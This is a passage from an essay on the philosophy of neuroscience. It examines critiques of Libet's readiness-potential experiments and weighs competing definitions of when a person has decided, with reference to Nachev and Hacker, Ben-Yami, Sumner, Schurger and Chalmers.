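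They are right about everyday speech, but a scientist studying digestion could define the start of lunch as the first swallow and time it to the millisecond. The result would be meaningful as long as the scientist did not present the definition as a discovery about lunch. Reported decision times can also be informative, although Kang and colleagues' experiment with moving dots showed this only for people who had evidence to weigh.

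Nachev and Hacker also question whether the RP belongs to the movement that follows it. When someone sees a cup, the brain areas that would control the hand nearest the handle can become active, even if the person doesn't intend to pick it up. Psychologists call such an opportunity for action an affordance. Nachev and Hacker suggest there are also *temporal* affordances. A student who is free to flex at any time may have brain activity related to flexing now, and similar activity for flexing a little earlier or later. Since the possible movements are identical, researchers could not separate these signals, and a movement-locked average would combine them into a ramp.

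The claim that temporal affordance contributes to the EEG is presented as part of a conceptual analysis, but it is a hypothesis about the brain that experiments can test. If the contribution were large, the classifier in the slideshow experiment should have been able to tell manual trials from automatic ones well before the press, because participants were free to press only in the manual trials. It mostly could not, though the experiment was small and could have missed a modest contribution.

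Nachev and Hacker argue that an action is voluntary if the person has two-way control, meaning that they can either do it or refrain. Their most useful proposal is that experimenters test for this control by signaling people to do something else just before they act. People can generally change course within about 200 ms, so brain activity much earlier than 200 ms before an act cannot have made it unavoidable. The Berlin team's pedal experiment, published two years later, is close to this test.

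They also argue that an earlier cause is not necessarily more important. If one brain signal predicts an action with 10 per cent accuracy and a later one predicts it with 90 per cent accuracy, the early signal does not determine the action just because it came first. They point out that anyone born with a primate brain is fairly likely to avoid spiders, but this doesn't determine what the person will do on meeting one.

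A further objection is that predictions like those of Soon and colleagues, which were right about 60 per cent of the time, do not show that the scanner could detect a leaning of which the participant was unaware. To show this, the researchers would have to compare the brain signal with the person's own inclination at the same moment. Participants who already leaned towards the left button might have predicted their choice better than the scanner did. Nachev and Hacker admit that this is hard to test, because people who had just said "left" would tend to press left.

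### Replies to Nachev and Hacker

Ben-Yami's (2014) commentary on Nachev and Hacker's paper, *Voluntary action and neural causation*, supports their general approach but thinks they concede too much. They allow that if an earlier brain event always accompanied an action, the action might turn out to be automatic. Ben-Yami replies with the example of a man who hits a table with his fist. The blow is voluntary because he would not have hit the table if someone had warned him not to. If the warning had come early enough, neither the brain event nor the blow would have occurred. So a brain event can cause a voluntary action, however reliably the two occur together.

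Ben-Yami's argument is persuasive about whether the blow was voluntary, but it leaves Libet's question open. The man could be responsive to warnings and still have settled unconsciously on hitting the table at that moment, so a defender of Libet could accept everything Ben-Yami says about voluntary action and continue to argue about awareness.

*Probabilistic antecedents of voluntary action are essential components of decision processes* (Sumner, 2014) defends research on early signals. If options compete in the brain, there will naturally be biases before the competition ends. Sumner thinks these biases are interesting and do not threaten voluntary decisions, because a decision consists of the interaction between such biases and incoming evidence. On this view, a signal that predicts choices with 60 per cent accuracy is part of a decision, and researchers would be wrong to ignore it or to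 treat it as the whole decision.

Schurger agrees in *Intentions and voluntary actions* (2014) that researchers often neglect conceptual clarity, but asks whether conceptual analysis helps them avoid mistakes or only exposes the mistakes afterward. He wants a more formal way of writing scientific arguments that reveals their hidden assumptions. Setting out Libet's argument in numbered steps partly does this, since anyone who filled in step 1 before the experiment would have noticed that the equipment could not measure D. The steps also suggest that the problem is less severe than Nachev and Hacker claim, because comparing D with W makes sense once researchers specify D, even if the result is less dramatic.

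### Whether any definition is better than the others

Some definitions may still be better than others. Chalmers recommends asking what role we want a decision to play and then finding what plays it. The moment when evidence stops counting is the best candidate if a decision should end the weighing of reasons, while threshold crossing is better if it should start the movement. The point of no return marks the person's last chance to refrain. Chalmers expects most philosophical terms to have several roles that different things fill, but he allows that one thing may sometimes fill them all better than its rivals. If one event did this for decisions, there would be good reason to call it *the* decision.

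Agreement between independent measures would support such a claim. Schurger and colleagues point out that W time, the point of no return and the jump in motor pathway excitability all fall within about the last 200 ms before muscle activity.

But two measurements can give the same number by accident. *Operationism again*, a contribution to a debate about Bridgman, gives the example of a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure round the belly that both read 37. The match is meaningless unless some concept connects the two measurements. The match between W time and the point of no return may also be partly accidental, because the figure for the point of no return includes the time people take to react to a red light.

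The measures would be better evidence of a single event if they moved together. For example, researchers could change the task so that the jump in excitability came 50 ms closer to muscle activity. If W time and the last moment for stopping also moved by about 50 ms, all three would probably depend on the same event. If only one of those two moved, researchers would have less reason to think so.

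A definition might also be better because it explains more. Schurger and colleagues argue that the late-decision account removes three puzzles. If people decide at RP onset, it is strange that they take so long to move, that the RP predicts movement so poorly, and that they report deciding so late. But the first and third are puzzles only if we already call RP onset the decision. Described without the word "decision", the results are that activity begins gradually, awareness follows, and then people move, which isn't a strange order. The poor predictions are still a problem for the claim that the early activity settles when people will move, so the late-decision account does have an advantage, but a smaller one than removing all three puzzles would give it.

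Responsibility gives the best reason to prefer the definition on which people have decided once they stop treating the question as open. Suppose two employees have each written an angry letter of resignation. One is still wondering whether to send it, while the other has made up her mind and is only waiting for the internet connection to come back. Brain activity in both might lean towards pressing "send", and both could still stop, but only the second has decided to resign. If the connection never came back, her manager could still reasonably say that she had been about to leave.

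Schurger, Roskies and Maoz apply a similar standard in their Scientific American article. They argue that disproving conscious free will requires evidence that people *settle* on a decision without being aware of it. They want a high standard partly because wrongly telling people that they lack free will could do considerable harm. That risk is a good reason to be careful about announcing a result, but it has no bearing on what happened in the brain.

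If responsibility depends on being settled, RP onset is a poor definition of a decision unless researchers can show that people are already settled when the RP begins. The point of no return is also a poor definition, because the second employee had decided while she could still stop. The evidence definition is closer, since someone who has settled a question normally stops responding to ordinary reasons for and against. Researchers could use it for choices that matter by giving people new reasons at different times and finding when those reasons no longer make a difference.

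This argument does not apply to when Libet's students flexed. They had no reason to prefer one moment to another, and nobody would praise or blame them for their timing. If a student was only following a policy of flexing when the urge came, researchers can call the threshold crossing a decision or not, whichever is more convenient. But if she wondered whether to act on an urge, researchers could be right or wrong about when she settled that question.
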